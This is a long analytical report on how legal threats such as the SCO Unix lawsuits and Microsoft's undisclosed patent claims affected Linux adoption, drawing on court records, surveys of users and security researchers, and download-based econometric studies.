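IBM had another defence in case the court found copying. In its motion to clear the Linux kernel of infringement, IBM (2006) pointed out that Caldera had itself distributed Linux for years under the GPL, the licence that lets anyone use, change and share the code. SCO answered that only a copyright owner can place its work under the GPL, that Caldera had not owned the Unix copyrights before 2001, and that SCO had never put a GPL notice on its own code after that.

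No court found that any Linux code infringed SCO's copyrights. A court eventually declared that IBM had not infringed the older Unix code, but only because SCO did not own it, so no one ruled on whether the 326 disputed lines came from Unix or whether copyright protected them.

### Who owned Unix

Novell said publicly in 2003 that it still owned the Unix copyrights because its 1995 contract with Santa Cruz had not transferred them. SCO sued Novell in 2004. In August 2007 Judge Kimball ruled that Novell owned the copyrights, and SCO filed for bankruptcy the next month. The Tenth Circuit reversed that ruling in *The SCO Group, Inc. v. Novell, Inc.* (2009) and sent the question to a jury. The jury also decided for Novell in 2010, and the appeals court upheld the verdict in 2011, so the companies that had received SCO's letters waited eight years to learn that SCO did not own the copyrights.

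SCO may have honestly believed that it owned the copyrights it claimed. Its slides quoted a June 2003 press release in which Novell conceded that an amendment to the contract "appears to support SCO's claim" to certain copyrights. The Tenth Circuit later described SCO's belief in its ownership as one that proved wrong. Since the appeals court thought the question was worth a trial, a lawsuit that relied on SCO's ownership would probably not have counted as a sham under the Supreme Court's test.

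### The money from Microsoft

In May 2003, two months after SCO sued IBM, Microsoft bought a licence to SCO's Unix technology, for which it paid more than $16 million in total. Sun Microsystems, which sold its own version of Unix, paid about $9 million for another licence. SCO's profit that year was $3.4 million, the highest in its history, so without Microsoft's money the company would probably have made a loss.

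Microsoft said it was respecting SCO's intellectual property and wanted its products to work with Unix. It did have a use for such a licence, since Valloppillil and Cohen had proposed a Unix add-on for Windows NT in 1998. But the payment also helped SCO continue its lawsuits and let it tell other companies that the world's largest software maker had taken its claims seriously.

The evidence on a second source of money is weaker. In October 2003, the investment fund BayStar and the Royal Bank of Canada invested $50 million in SCO. The following March, Raymond published a leaked email in which an SCO consultant wrote that Microsoft would have brought in $86 million, including the BayStar investment. Raymond's index labels the email a leaked Microsoft document, but it came from SCO's side. SCO confirmed that the email was genuine but said the consultant had misunderstood the deal.

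In 2006 BayStar's manager, Lawrence Goldfarb, gave IBM a sworn statement. He said a Microsoft executive had suggested investing in SCO and assured him that Microsoft would guarantee the investment in some way, but had then stopped returning his calls. Microsoft denied agreeing to any guarantee. By then Goldfarb had fallen out with SCO over the investment, and no written guarantee has been found. His statement is good evidence that someone at Microsoft encouraged the deal, but weaker evidence that Microsoft promised to cover the losses.

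### A surviving claim and a small settlement

SCO dropped most of its claims against IBM after it lost to Novell, and the trial court rejected the rest in 2016. In 2018 the Tenth Circuit revived one of them. According to SCO, IBM had released an unusable version of the Monterey system in May 2001 so it could claim the right to put Santa Cruz's code in AIX, IBM's own version of Unix. The release lacked a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. An IBM employee had written in an email, "I know the fine lines we are walking here." The judges decided a jury could reasonably find that IBM had acted deceptively.

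SCO had at least one respectable claim against IBM, but it concerned AIX and gave Linux users no reason to buy a licence. SCO did not have this claim in mind when it sued, because it discovered the evidence later, in documents that IBM had to hand over.

SCO's bankruptcy trustee settled with IBM in August 2021. IBM agreed to pay $14.25 million, less than 0.3 percent of the $5 billion SCO had once demanded. In return, the trustee gave up all claims against IBM and Red Hat, according to WRAL TechWire. The court then dismissed the case for good and left each side to pay its own lawyers, in an order that Practical Technology reproduced. The trustee still thought SCO would win, but he told the bankruptcy court that a jury might award less than SCO wanted, that the Monterey contract might limit damages to $5 million, and that IBM might win its counterclaims, as Slashdot's *After 18 Years, SCO's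 IBM Litigation May Be Settled for $14.5 Million* (2021) shows.

Xinuos, which had bought SCO's Unix business, sued IBM and Red Hat over Unix code in 2021. *IBM Defeats Software Co In Copyright Fight At 2nd Circ* reports that Xinuos lost because it had waited too long to sue.

SCO's public claims were vague, and it was asking Linux users for money long before it had identified the code in question. Its record on getting the claims settled is mixed, since it went to court at great expense but withheld evidence that the court had ordered it to disclose and asked for a later trial. IBM and Red Hat, not SCO, asked judges for a clear ruling on Linux.

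SCO sold a rival operating system, so it could gain if the uncertainty drove customers away from Linux, but it could sell Linux licences only to customers who stayed. Its share price also rose sharply for a while. SCO argued in its slides that the rise of Linux as a competitor justified suing when it did. This was a reasonable legal argument, because an owner may ignore an infringement until it starts to cost money, but it also confirms that competition was one reason for the timing.

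### From 283 patents to 235

Copyright protects the way a programmer has written something, while a patent can cover a method however anyone writes it. A programmer can therefore infringe a patent without ever having seen it or the owner's product. Linux developers could compare their code with old Unix code to look for copying, but they had no practical way to check it against every patent.

In August 2004 Open Source Risk Management, a company that sold insurance against lawsuits over open-source software, reported that its patent lawyer, Dan Ravicher, had found 283 patents that Linux might infringe if courts upheld them. He had found no patent already upheld in court that Linux infringed. Microsoft held 27 of the 283, and about a third belonged to companies that supported Linux, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard.

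The company did not publish a list. It had a legitimate reason, because US courts can triple the damages for knowingly infringing a patent, so developers may be safer if they haven't read the list. But without the list, outsiders could not check the figure, and the company had insurance to sell to people worried by it.

Within months, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, was citing the study as a reason to be wary of Linux. Ravicher protested that Ballmer had misrepresented it. He argued that any large program might infringe some patents, and that he had no reason to think Linux was at greater risk than proprietary software. The count of 283 meant little without a similar count for Windows, which he had not made.

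Microsoft made its own claim in May 2007. Its general counsel, Brad Smith, and its head of licensing, Horacio Gutierrez, told Fortune magazine that Linux and other open-source programs infringed 235 Microsoft patents. Gutierrez divided them into groups:

| Software | Microsoft patents allegedly infringed |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 42 |
| Graphical interfaces for Linux | 65 |
| OpenOffice, a rival to Microsoft Office | 45 |
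| Email programs | 15 |
| Other open-source programs | 68 |

He did not identify any of the patents. According to Fortune, Microsoft feared that open-source advocates would start challenging the patents if it named them. A company can have honest reasons to avoid dozens of legal challenges at once, but those challenges would have shown which patents were valid. A demand letter this vague could count as evidence of bad faith under the law Vermont passed six years later.

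### Novell, TomTom and Microsoft's change of course

Microsoft had by then found a way to earn money from the uncertainty. In November 2006 it agreed with Novell, which now sold a version of Linux called SUSE, that neither company would sue the other's customers over patents. Microsoft paid $240 million for certificates that its customers could exchange for SUSE subscriptions and $108 million for the patent agreement. Novell agreed to pay Microsoft at least $40 million over five years.

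Two weeks later Ballmer said that Linux used Microsoft's intellectual property and that companies running versions other than Novell's SUSE had an undisclosed liability on their balance sheets. Novell's chief executive replied in an open letter that the deal was not an admission that Linux infringed anything. The two companies said the deal was meant to make Windows and Linux work together, which many customers wanted. But Microsoft's promise not to sue Novell's customers was more valuable to them if they thought Microsoft might sue everyone else, so Ballmer's remark also made SUSE more attractive than Red Hat's Linux.

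Ballmer told Fortune that Microsoft honoured other companies' intellectual property and expected open-source companies to follow the same rules. Microsoft did pay other companies for patents, but a company paying for patents could normally find out which ones it was paying for.

In February 2009 Microsoft finally named some patents when it sued TomTom, a Dutch maker of car navigation devices that ran on Linux. Three of the eight patents it listed concerned how TomTom's Linux software handled files, and two of those covered a method of storing long file names in FAT, a format that cameras and memory cards commonly used. Microsoft said its target was TomTom, not Linux. TomTom countersued over its own patents in March, and the companies settled later that month. TomTom agreed to pay Microsoft an undisclosed sum and to remove the disputed file-name features within two years.

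Microsoft again settled privately before any court could rule, so it remained unclear whether the patents were valid, but developers at least knew what they covered. Within a few months Andrew Tridgell, an Australian programmer, published a change to Linux meant to avoid the file-name patents. Microsoft's earlier claims were much less specific, and nobody could have written such a change in response to the figure of 235 patents.

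Microsoft went on to collect patent fees from makers of phones that ran Android, which is based on Linux. It changed course as its business came to depend more on Linux, which many of its cloud customers ran. In October 2018 it joined the Open Invention Network, whose members promise not to use their patents against a defined set of Linux software. Microsoft joined with about 60,000 patents. Erich Andersen, a deputy general counsel, acknowledged past friction with open-source developers over patents and said that Microsoft wanted to help protect Linux. Microsoft's joining reduced the threat to members far more than any court ruling had. Its earlier claims may still have been true, since a company may stop enforcing valid patents when that is no longer profitable.

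### What the records leave out

Such documents can show how employees reasoned, who paid whom and how a legal claim ended, but they are a biased sample. The Halloween memos became public because someone wanted to embarrass Microsoft or help Linux, and IBM chose which of SCO's documents to quote. Many questions about legal merit also went unanswered because companies settled or because a case was decided on other grounds, as with SCO's copyright claim.

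The records are much less useful for finding out whether anyone stopped using open-source software. IBM told the appeals court that some companies had bought licences from SCO to avoid the risk of liability. This suggests they took the threat seriously, but a company that buys a Linux licence presumably intends to keep using Linux.

In its claims for lost business, SCO listed 14 former customers that had moved to Linux and 156 other Linux users, whose names it had taken from an IBM document. Neither side had a reason to collect the names of companies that had considered Linux and decided against it.

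Even with sworn evidence, it was hard to establish why a company had changed its plans. SCO argued that partners such as Oracle and Intel had reduced their business with it because IBM had told them to. Executives from those companies swore that, as far as they knew, IBM had not. A customer that turned down Linux in 2003 might have blamed SCO, the cost of retraining staff or a lack of suitable programs, and might not have known which mattered most.

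The threats could have deterred some people from using Linux even as the number of users rose. Valloppillil and Cohen reproduced figures from Forbes magazine that put the number of Linux users at 1.5 million in 1996, 3.5 million in 1997 and 7.5 million in 1998. If a legal threat had kept away a million of the 1998 users, the number would still have almost doubled from 1997.

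## What users and researchers say in surveys

Companies rarely record which software they decided not to use, so several organisations have asked customers whether legal threats put them off Linux. Others have asked security researchers and biologists similar questions.

### Microsoft's telephone survey

Microsoft commissioned one of the earliest of these surveys. Between late July and September 2001, interviewers telephoned software developers, IT staff and business managers in the United States, Brazil, France, Germany, Sweden and Japan. In November 2002 Raymond published a leaked Microsoft memo on the results as *Halloween VII*. He wrote in his introduction that the memo had been presented that September at an internal review of Linux in Berlin (quoted in Brooks, 2002, *Halloween VII*, a mailing-list post). *Microsoft Memo* (Bekker, 2002) reported that people familiar with the memo had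 confirmed it was genuine, though the news site LinuxDevices could not confirm this independently.

The interviewers asked people what they thought of open-source software, then read them statements that Microsoft had prepared, including several criticisms. Most of the criticisms had little effect. Of the respondents who knew Linux, 86 percent already liked it. When told that open-source and proprietary software cost about the same once a buyer counts everything needed to run them, 49 percent of respondents said this made them like open source more. Low cost was the most common reason people gave for supporting open source, so the statement may have reminded them of that advantage.

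Seventy-four percent of Americans and 82 percent of Swedes said that the risk of being sued over Linux patent violations made them less favourable towards Linux. No other message had a strong effect on any audience, according to the memo passage that Terekhov quoted on another mailing list in *Re* (2006). Abstract arguments about intellectual property did not work, and the memo advised Microsoft to tie them to "concrete actions".

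The memo's summary nevertheless lists patent violations among the "only marginally effective" messages. Both statements could be true if the message failed in the other four countries.

Customers can check a claim about cost against their own accounts, but they can't check a claim about unnamed patents, and they would have to pay for any lawsuit over those patents. The survey answers fit Ellsberg's theory about losses that people cannot rule out.

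The survey is also relevant to Microsoft's intent, because it gave people there evidence by September 2002 that fear of lawsuits could work where their other criticisms failed. Raymond took the memo's phrase "concrete actions" as a hint that Microsoft might sue over patents, mainly to scare users. But the phrase is ambiguous, and the memo is not enough to establish that the survey led to Microsoft's later claim about 235 patents.

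The exact percentages are unreliable. The copy of the memo's summary that Raju posted to a free-software mailing list includes a warning that samples outside the United States were "extremely small", and the Dutch magazine Computable noted that the memo gave no sample sizes. If 50 Swedes answered, the margin of error on the 82 percent would be about 11 points either way, and with 20 it would be about 17. Respondents were also reacting to a statement they had just heard over the telephone, whereas someone choosing software for a company would have time to hear the other side and ask a lawyer.

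### Customers after the SCO lawsuit

In late 2003 the Robert Frances Group, an IT consulting firm, asked 15 companies whether SCO's lawsuit against IBM was affecting their plans for Linux. It found no slowdown, according to Floyd's *New Survey Finds No Linux ‘Chill’ From SCO Suit*. About half of the companies had consulted their legal departments, and none had concluded that it was liable. Many thought that Linux's licence, the GPL, protected them completely. Floyd names no outside sponsor for the survey.

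Fifteen companies are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Even if the firm had picked them at random and none had slowed down, as many as 18 percent of all companies might have been doing so. At least five other companies declined to comment when Floyd asked about their plans. Companies nervous about SCO had good reason to keep quiet, because SCO was looking for Linux users to sue. George Weiss of the research firm Gartner had advised clients not to disclose details of their Linux systems.

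Other pollsters asked more people:

- The trade magazine InternetWeek asked its readers in July 2003 whether they would change their plans for Linux, as *Linux Users Standing Fast Despite SCO Legal Threats, InternetWeek Readers Say* (2003) reported.
- Evans Data, a research company that sells its surveys to subscribers, questioned more than 400 Linux developers that same month for *Only One in Ten Linux Developers Said the SCO Lawsuit will Impact* (2003). LinuxInsider's *Survey* describes its follow-up in spring 2004.
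- The investment bank Credit Suisse First Boston asked 100 chief information officers whether they had reconsidered their Linux plans, according to *Who’s afraid of SCO Group?*
- InformationWeek's *Linux's Life Beyond Servers* reports a survey of businesses that followed SCO's suits against AutoZone and DaimlerChrysler.

| Survey | People asked | Share reporting an effect |
|---|---|---|
| InternetWeek, July 2003 | Magazine readers | At most 9% would change their plans |
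| Evans Data, July 2003 | Linux developers | 12% expected an effect on their company's adoption |
| Credit Suisse First Boston | Chief information officers with Linux plans | At most 16% had reconsidered them |
| Evans Data, spring 2004, in LinuxInsider | Linux developers | 13% expected an effect on their company's adoption |
| InformationWeek | Businesses | 9% had limited, postponed or ruled out open source; 24% said it was too soon to tell |

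The surveys differ in their questions and samples, but all of them suggest that SCO affected only about one in ten of those asked. That would still be a substantial loss for a company that sold Linux. The true share could be higher, because some of the surveys asked people who were unlikely to have given up on Linux, such as Linux developers, few of whom would work at a company that had abandoned it. Bill Claybrook, an analyst, also told LinuxInsider that developers had a stake in saying that SCO was wrong, because if anyone had copied Unix code into Linux, it was a developer.

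Far fewer people reported changing their plans in these surveys than told Microsoft's interviewers that a lawsuit would make them like Linux less. The questions were not equivalent, because SCO claimed copyrights rather than patents, and a manager may like a product less and still buy it. Customers had also had time to get advice. In the spring 2004 Evans survey, nearly 60 percent of developers had evaluated the intellectual-property risks of Linux, and more than 90 percent thought SCO's claim to own code in it had no merit. Two in five still wanted Linux distributors to offer guarantees against the effects of the suit.

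Instead of surveying companies, the internet research company Netcraft looked at what they did. Its *SCO lawsuit will the enterprises take notice* examined about 24,000 websites belonging to 1,500 large companies, a list that probably overlapped heavily with the companies that had received SCO's letters two months earlier. These companies were increasingly using Linux for their websites, according to Linux Today's *Web Sites Unfazed by SCO Threats*. But websites were where a cautious company was least likely to avoid Linux. Weiss had advised clients to separate harmless uses like these from high-performance systems, and to delay the latter until the end of March 2004 where they could, so a company that followed his advice would have looked unaffected in Netcraft's data.

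Microsoft paid for another survey, of some 1,700 resellers and custom software developers in seven countries. eWeek reported that Linux use among the small and medium-sized firms had doubled from 6 to 12 percent between 2001 and 2002 and then stopped growing. Legal fears might have contributed to the halt, but so might many other things, and usage figures alone are not enough to separate them.

By 2007 customers seemed more worried about infringement. Datamation reported that IDC, a market research firm, had surveyed corporate software users and found that possible copyright and patent infringement was the main obstacle to adopting more open-source software. Concern about the availability of support was a close second. Microsoft had made its claim about 235 patents only a few months earlier, which may have increased concern, but a single survey cannot show a rise. IDC did not publish the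 survey, and Datamation does not give its sample size or sponsor.

IDC's finding is compatible with the mild effects other pollsters found in 2003 and 2004, because the largest worry on a list can still be small. Both worries ranked below the attractions of open source, such as its low cost, and half of the users said their organisations had an objective and a budget for open-source software that year. Legal fear may have limited these companies' use of open source without stopping it.

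### Security researchers and the companies they test

Companies sometimes threaten to sue security researchers who look for flaws in their products. In 2016 a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, surveyed researchers and technology companies about how they report and handle flaws. It received almost 700 responses, according to NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Security Disclosure*. Of the 414 researchers who answered, 60 percent gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw.

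The question concerned what researchers do after finding a flaw, so the 60 percent figure does not show that any of them had given up research. In fact, 92 percent said they generally coordinated disclosure with the company in some way. According to Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*, NTIA concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se" but might change how researchers disclose flaws. The sample was also self-selected. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys*, a 2016 post by the security company Rapid7, linked openly to the questionnaires, and people who had been in a dispute had more reason to click.

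*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, is a more careful study, funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. The team first recruited two academics and two independent researchers with strong reputations, who wrote to 75 makers of consumer software and electronics for permission to test a particular product. Permission gives researchers some legal protection, because a company that has agreed to a test will find it much harder to sue over it.

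Three other researchers agreed to help write these letters but then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with regularly.

The main analysis covered 53 companies. It excluded 16 that were contacted only by email and never replied, and 6 that the researchers stopped corresponding with, usually because the company wanted a phone call. Of the 53, 15 gave permission, 5 refused, and 33 never gave a definite answer. Permission often came with conditions, and four companies wanted editorial control over the published findings.

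Among companies that replied, academics received permission from 13 of 33 and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Independent researchers had also contacted all 16 companies that never replied, and counting those would lower their rate to 2 of 36. This supports the idea that legal uncertainty affects researchers unevenly. However, the academics happened to contact more companies that already had a public policy for handling reports of flaws (15 of 33, against 3 of 20), and such companies seemed somewhat more willing to give permission. Each group had only two people, so personal reputation may also have mattered.

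Gamero-Garrido and colleagues invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists to take an anonymous survey, and 110 vulnerability researchers completed enough of it to be included. They rated five possible reasons for not having studied a particular product. To avoid leading people towards the legal answer, the survey listed legal concerns alongside four other reasons, including a lack of computing infrastructure and the time the study would take, and randomized the order.

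More than 38 percent of respondents agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from studying a product. They were about 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with the other reasons, on average. Twenty-two percent had received a legal threat, but only two people had been sued over their research. About half had feared legal action at some point, and just over half of those said the fear had made them change or abandon a project. One wrote, "I sat on a vuln [vulnerability] for a decade", and others published anonymously.

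A quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a product. Some may have avoided legal trouble so routinely that they no longer thought of it as fear, or they may have read the question carelessly. The low response rate is a bigger problem than this inconsistency, because people with strong feelings about legal threats were probably more likely to take part.

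For *Under Pressure*, the journalists Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists online from December 2025 to January 2026, asking what they did after receiving a legal threat. Fifty-two percent of the researchers had received one. Among all respondents who had been threatened, 73 percent consulted a lawyer and 63 percent did not retract or change their work. Some of those who backed down had no lawyer, while others had employers who did not want to risk a lawsuit.

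A threat may therefore do more damage to work not yet started than to finished work. Forty-four percent of respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said fear of threats had affected their research or reporting. But that question covered threats from criminals as well as legal threats. Doe and Whittaker recruited respondents through their own sites and social media, and acknowledge that people who had received threats were more likely to take part.

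*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes interviews with dozens of computer science researchers in the United States and Britain, and with lawyers who had helped many others. Some researchers had abandoned projects, and some had kept the flaws they found to themselves. One said that a stranger had offered a large sum for a collection of such flaws and for the researcher's silence. The researcher was tempted but refused.

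The interviewees mentioned contract law most often, ahead of the anti-hacking laws that usually get more attention, because testing an online service can break its terms of use. Many had mixed or poor experiences with university lawyers, whose job is to protect the university. People who had worked in both universities and industry generally felt safer in industry. Academics may have an advantage over independent researchers but still face more legal risk than company employees. Pisaniello and colleagues warn that their data do not support numerical comparisons, so the interviews show how legal fear can stop a project but not how often.

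### Biologists who rarely looked for patents

Academic biologists faced a legal risk at least as real, and most ignored it. In 2002, a US federal appeals court made clear in *Madey v. Duke* that university researchers have no general exemption from patent lawsuits. A National Academies committee then funded a survey to find out whether patents were holding back research.

For *Patents, Material Transfers and Access to Research Inputs in Biomedical Research* (2005), Walsh, Cho and Cohen mailed questionnaires to 1,125 researchers at universities, hospitals, government laboratories and other non-profit institutions in autumn 2004. They received 414 replies, a 40 percent response rate after excluding people who had retired, died or could not be reached. They asked mostly about specific events in the previous two years, which people remember better than general impressions.

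Only 5 percent of respondents regularly checked for patents that might affect their research. About 1 percent had been delayed by more than a month because of someone else's patent, and nobody in the random sample had stopped a project because of one. Twenty-two percent had received a notice from their university to respect patents, up from 15 percent five years earlier, but they were no more likely to check for patents than those who had not received one.

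Patents these biologists did not know about could not deter them. In earlier interviews, some researchers who knew they might be infringing believed a research exemption protected them. Security researchers, by contrast, know which company makes the product they are testing and often have to contact it about the flaws they find. Researchers probably have to encounter a legal risk in some such way before it changes what they do.

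Patents mattered more where more money was at stake. In a separate sample of people studying three commercially valuable proteins, 3 percent had stopped a project in the previous two years because of a patent. Industry scientists were also more likely than academics to look for patents and to have trouble with them.

Access to physical materials was a more common obstacle than patents. Nineteen percent of the academics did not receive the material they had most recently requested from another laboratory. The main reasons academics gave for not sharing were the effort involved and scientific competition.

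This sample was better than those in the security surveys. Walsh and colleagues drew it at random from the membership lists of professional societies, limited to people at leading research institutions. They also compared a subset of respondents with people who had not replied. The two groups had similar numbers of patents, but the people who had not replied had somewhat more publications. But the survey could not count students who had chosen another subject because of patents.

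### No survey of AI safety researchers

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking AI safety researchers, or red-teamers who attack AI systems to find weaknesses, whether legal fears have kept them from a project. Surveys of other fields are an imperfect substitute. Security researchers mostly worry about the company whose product they are testing, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has already let people download and study it. A researcher who modifies such a model might worry more about what strangers will do with the result. The surveyed biologists worked under a legal rule that a court had recently clarified, while the law on harm from open-weight models is unsettled.

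A useful survey of AI researchers could ask about particular projects in the past two years, as Walsh and colleagues did. Like Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, it could also list legal worries alongside other obstacles, which for AI researchers could include a shortage of computing power. It should ask researchers who switched to a smaller model why they switched, and people who have left the field why they left. It should also include the university lawyers who advise on such projects, since a researcher may never learn why a university turned a project down.

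## Open-source projects before and after lawsuits and patent pledges

Unlike surveys, which record what people say about legal threats, download records show what they did. But downloads rise and fall for many reasons, so a researcher also needs to estimate what would have happened without the threat. Wen, Forman and Graham (2013) estimated this in *The Impact of Intellectual Property Rights Enforcement on Open Source Software Project Success* using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

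### Two lawsuits and the projects near them

The data came from SourceForge, then the largest website for open-source projects. Wen, Forman and Graham chose two lawsuits because they were well publicised and had taken developers by surprise. In the first, SCO sued IBM in March 2003. In the second, FireStar and DataTern sued Red Hat in June 2006, accusing it of infringing a patent on a way of connecting certain programs to databases. The disputed code was part of JBoss, a set of programs on which companies build business applications.

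The researchers expected the SCO suit to hurt two groups of projects. The first was kernel projects, which worked on the core of Linux and might contain some of the code SCO claimed, because open-source developers often reuse each other's work. The second was business programs that ran only on Linux, because a company using one would have to replace it if a court stopped people from using Linux. All other active projects formed the control group.

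Wen's doctoral dissertation, *The Implications of Incumbent Intellectual Property Strategies for Open Source Software Success* (2012), contains a longer account of the study. Its examples of kernel projects include a small version of Linux called TinyLinux and a version for old Amiga computers. One of the business programs is gShop, which runs shop tills. Wen found the business programs by searching project descriptions for words such as "enterprise" and "company", so some business programs probably ended up in the control group by mistake.

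The study measured user interest by monthly downloads and developer activity by the number of requests for fixes or new features that a project's developers completed each month. The records for the SCO case cover the fourteen months before the lawsuit and five months starting with the filing. They stop in July 2003 because Red Hat sued SCO that August, which could have changed people's minds about the risk.

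### The equation

Leaving out some detail, the equation for downloads is

log(*D*) = α + β₀*L* + β₁*LK* + β₂*LB* + γ*X* + *v* + ε

- *D* is the number of times people downloaded a project in a given month. Taking the logarithm means that a halving counts the same for a small project as for a large one.
- *L* is 1 from March 2003 onwards and 0 before. β₀ is therefore the change in the control group.
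- *K* is 1 for kernel projects and *B* is 1 for business programs. β₁ and β₂ measure how differently these groups changed from the control group.
- *X* stands for other things that might affect downloads, such as the time of year, the number of developers and how much code they had changed that month. γ measures their effects.
- *v* is a constant for each project, which absorbs lasting differences in popularity.
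- α is an overall constant, and ε is whatever the rest of the equation does not explain.

Wen estimated β₂ at about −0.42. Since *e*^−0.42 is about 0.66, business programs had about 34 percent fewer downloads than if their downloads had changed in step with the control group's.

If one of these programs had 1,000 downloads a month before the lawsuit, and downloads of control projects then grew by 20 percent, the program should have reached 1,200 without the lawsuit. A relative decline of 34 percent would leave it with 1,200 × 0.66 = 792. The lawsuit would therefore have reduced its monthly downloads by 408, although they fell by only 208 from their earlier level. If downloads of control projects had grown by 60 percent, the program would have reached 1,600 × 0.66 = 1,056, more than before the lawsuit despite the same relative decline.

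### What happened after the filings

The table gives the published results for the SCO case. The number of projects in each group and the uncertainty ranges are calculated from the averages and standard errors in Wen's dissertation.

| Group and measure | Projects in the group | Fall relative to controls | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel projects, downloads | About 67 | 15% | 0.5–28% |
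| Business programs, downloads | About 17 | 34% | 12–51% |
| Kernel projects, developer activity | About 21 | 45% | 20–63% |
| Business programs, developer activity | About 2 | 86% | 32–97% |

(The dissertation's summary gives 60 percent instead of 45, apparently because it treats a coefficient of −0.60 as a percentage.)

*The Impact of Intellectual Property Enforcement on Open Source Software Adoption* (Wen, Forman and Graham, 2010), an earlier conference paper, covered only downloads. It reported relative declines of 14 percent for kernel projects and 37 percent for business programs in a panel of 3,928 projects. The later analysis used a panel of the same size but accounted more fully for differences between projects, such as changes in the number of developers.

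The Red Hat case showed a similar pattern. The dissertation reports that downloads fell, relative to controls, by about 13 percent for projects that used similar database technology and by about 17 percent for projects that ran on JBoss. Developer activity fell by about 90 percent in the first group and about 84 percent in the second.

The figures for developer activity show the largest changes but are the least reliable. The SCO estimate for business programs seems to rest on two projects, and the Red Hat estimates on about four and five. An average project in the SCO sample completed only five or six requests a month, so in a group of two, one busy developer changing jobs could produce most of an 86 percent fall. The usual formula for the range of uncertainty also does not work well with so few projects.

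### Were the groups already drifting apart?

Difference-in-differences assumes that the affected projects would have followed the same trend as the control group if nobody had sued. To test this, Wen, Forman and Graham added a false lawsuit to their analysis, covering the three months before the real one. If the real lawsuit caused the decline, the affected projects should not have declined in those months.

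Downloads of business programs did decline, but in the conference paper they were already 18 percent lower, relative to controls, in the three months before SCO sued. The dissertation has almost the same estimate for this early decline, but it is no longer statistically significant. The margin of error is wider because the dissertation accounts for the similarity of a project's downloads from one month to the next. Compared with those three months alone, downloads fell by about a quarter after the lawsuit, rather than a third.

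In January 2003, in the middle of the false-lawsuit period, SCO announced its plan to sell licences to Linux users, so some businesses may have reacted early. This is less likely given that downloads of kernel projects rose by about 16 percent relative to controls in the same three months. Part of the later fall in these downloads may have been the end of a temporary rise.

The check is weakest for developer activity in the Red Hat case. The dissertation's estimates imply that activity had already fallen by about half in JBoss projects before FireStar and DataTern sued, and by almost two-thirds in the projects with similar technology. These falls are also not statistically significant, but with only four or five projects in a group, even large changes would rarely be. Red Hat had bought JBoss two months before the lawsuit, which might also have changed developers' plans.

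The effect on Linux-only business programs was smaller when Wen compared them only with business programs that could run on other systems. Their downloads fell by about 26 percent relative to that group, and the evidence for this decline was weak. The dissertation found no significant decline across all Linux-only programs, including games and hobby projects, so the lawsuit had no clear effect on the typical Linux program. This pattern fits the theory that users with more to lose are easier to deter.

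### What downloads leave out

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Some people download a program only to look at the code, while a company may download it once and install it on a hundred machines. The data would also leave out a company that kept using gShop but decided against a second Linux project.

The study of downloads included only projects that someone had downloaded in every month of the period. This excluded thousands of abandoned student exercises, but also any project that lost all its users after SCO sued. Wen reports similar results with a looser rule that required downloads in only one month. Neither sample can include projects that people decided not to start because of the lawsuit.

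The lawsuits could have affected the control group too. If SCO made companies nervous about all open-source software, control projects also lost users and the study understates the harm. It overstates the harm if some users moved from Linux programs to control projects. The control group's downloads fell by 38 percent after the SCO suit and rose by 71 percent after the Red Hat suit, but ordinary trends in the use of SourceForge could explain both changes, so they don't show whether either effect occurred.

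Something else may also have hurt small business programs for Linux in 2003. For instance, businesses may have had less need for free programs as large software companies released Linux versions of their own products. This would have had the same effect on download figures as legal fear. The similar results from 2006 make a coincidence less likely, although they come from a different kind of legal claim.

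Five months is also too short to tell whether users had left for good or were waiting for a ruling. In theory, those who were waiting would come back after it, but SCO's claim to own the Unix copyrights went unsettled for years.

The study gives fairly good evidence that downloads of a few kinds of Linux project fell behind after SCO sued, and that legal fear was a likely cause. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, and the figures for developers are too fragile to rely on.

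### A lawsuit over medical images

In *Patent Trolls and Technology Diffusion*, Tucker (2011) used a better comparison group to study a different patent dispute. In November 2005 Acacia, a company that buys patents to earn licensing fees, announced that it had bought two patents on storing and sending medical images. In September 2007 its subsidiary sued five large makers of hospital software, including General Electric and Siemens.

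The same five companies also sold hospitals software that handled only text, such as doctors' notes, and the patents did not cover that software. Tucker compared sales of the two kinds of product in a database of purchases by 4,829 American hospitals. Sales of imaging software fell by a third relative to the companies' text software. Financial trouble probably doesn't explain the drop, because it would have reduced sales of both. Nor had hospitals lost interest in imaging software, since Tucker found no significant change in imaging sales at companies that Acacia had not sued.

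In fact, hospitals invited more bids for both kinds of software during this period. The change came from the sellers. The companies Acacia had sued released no new models or versions of their imaging products during the case. Tucker suggests they feared triple damages for wilful infringement if they kept developing a product they knew was in dispute. All five eventually bought licences from Acacia.

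People may therefore stop adopting a product because its makers have stopped improving it, even if they aren't worried themselves. Wen, Forman and Graham mostly describe the opposite order, in which users leave and developers then lose motivation. Both could have happened to Linux projects. A slowdown in programming probably doesn't explain the whole decline, since the download estimates account for the number of developers and the amount of new code.

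Acacia made no imaging software, so it was not trying to take customers from the companies it sued, but it benefited from a long lawsuit because delay pressures a manufacturer to settle. The lost sales were a side effect. A legal dispute can evidently hold back a technology even when no competitor wants it to.

### Linux servers sold better than ever

While some Linux projects were losing ground on SourceForge, companies were buying more Linux servers every year. The research firm IDC publishes quarterly estimates of server makers' factory revenue. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC Server Market Ends Nine-Quarter Skid* (2003), this includes everything that ships with a new machine, from the operating system to the cables. Several trade publications reported IDC's figures for Linux:

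- Proffitt (2003), in *IDC Releases Server Numbers; IBM, HP Each Claim #1*, covered the last quarter before SCO sued.
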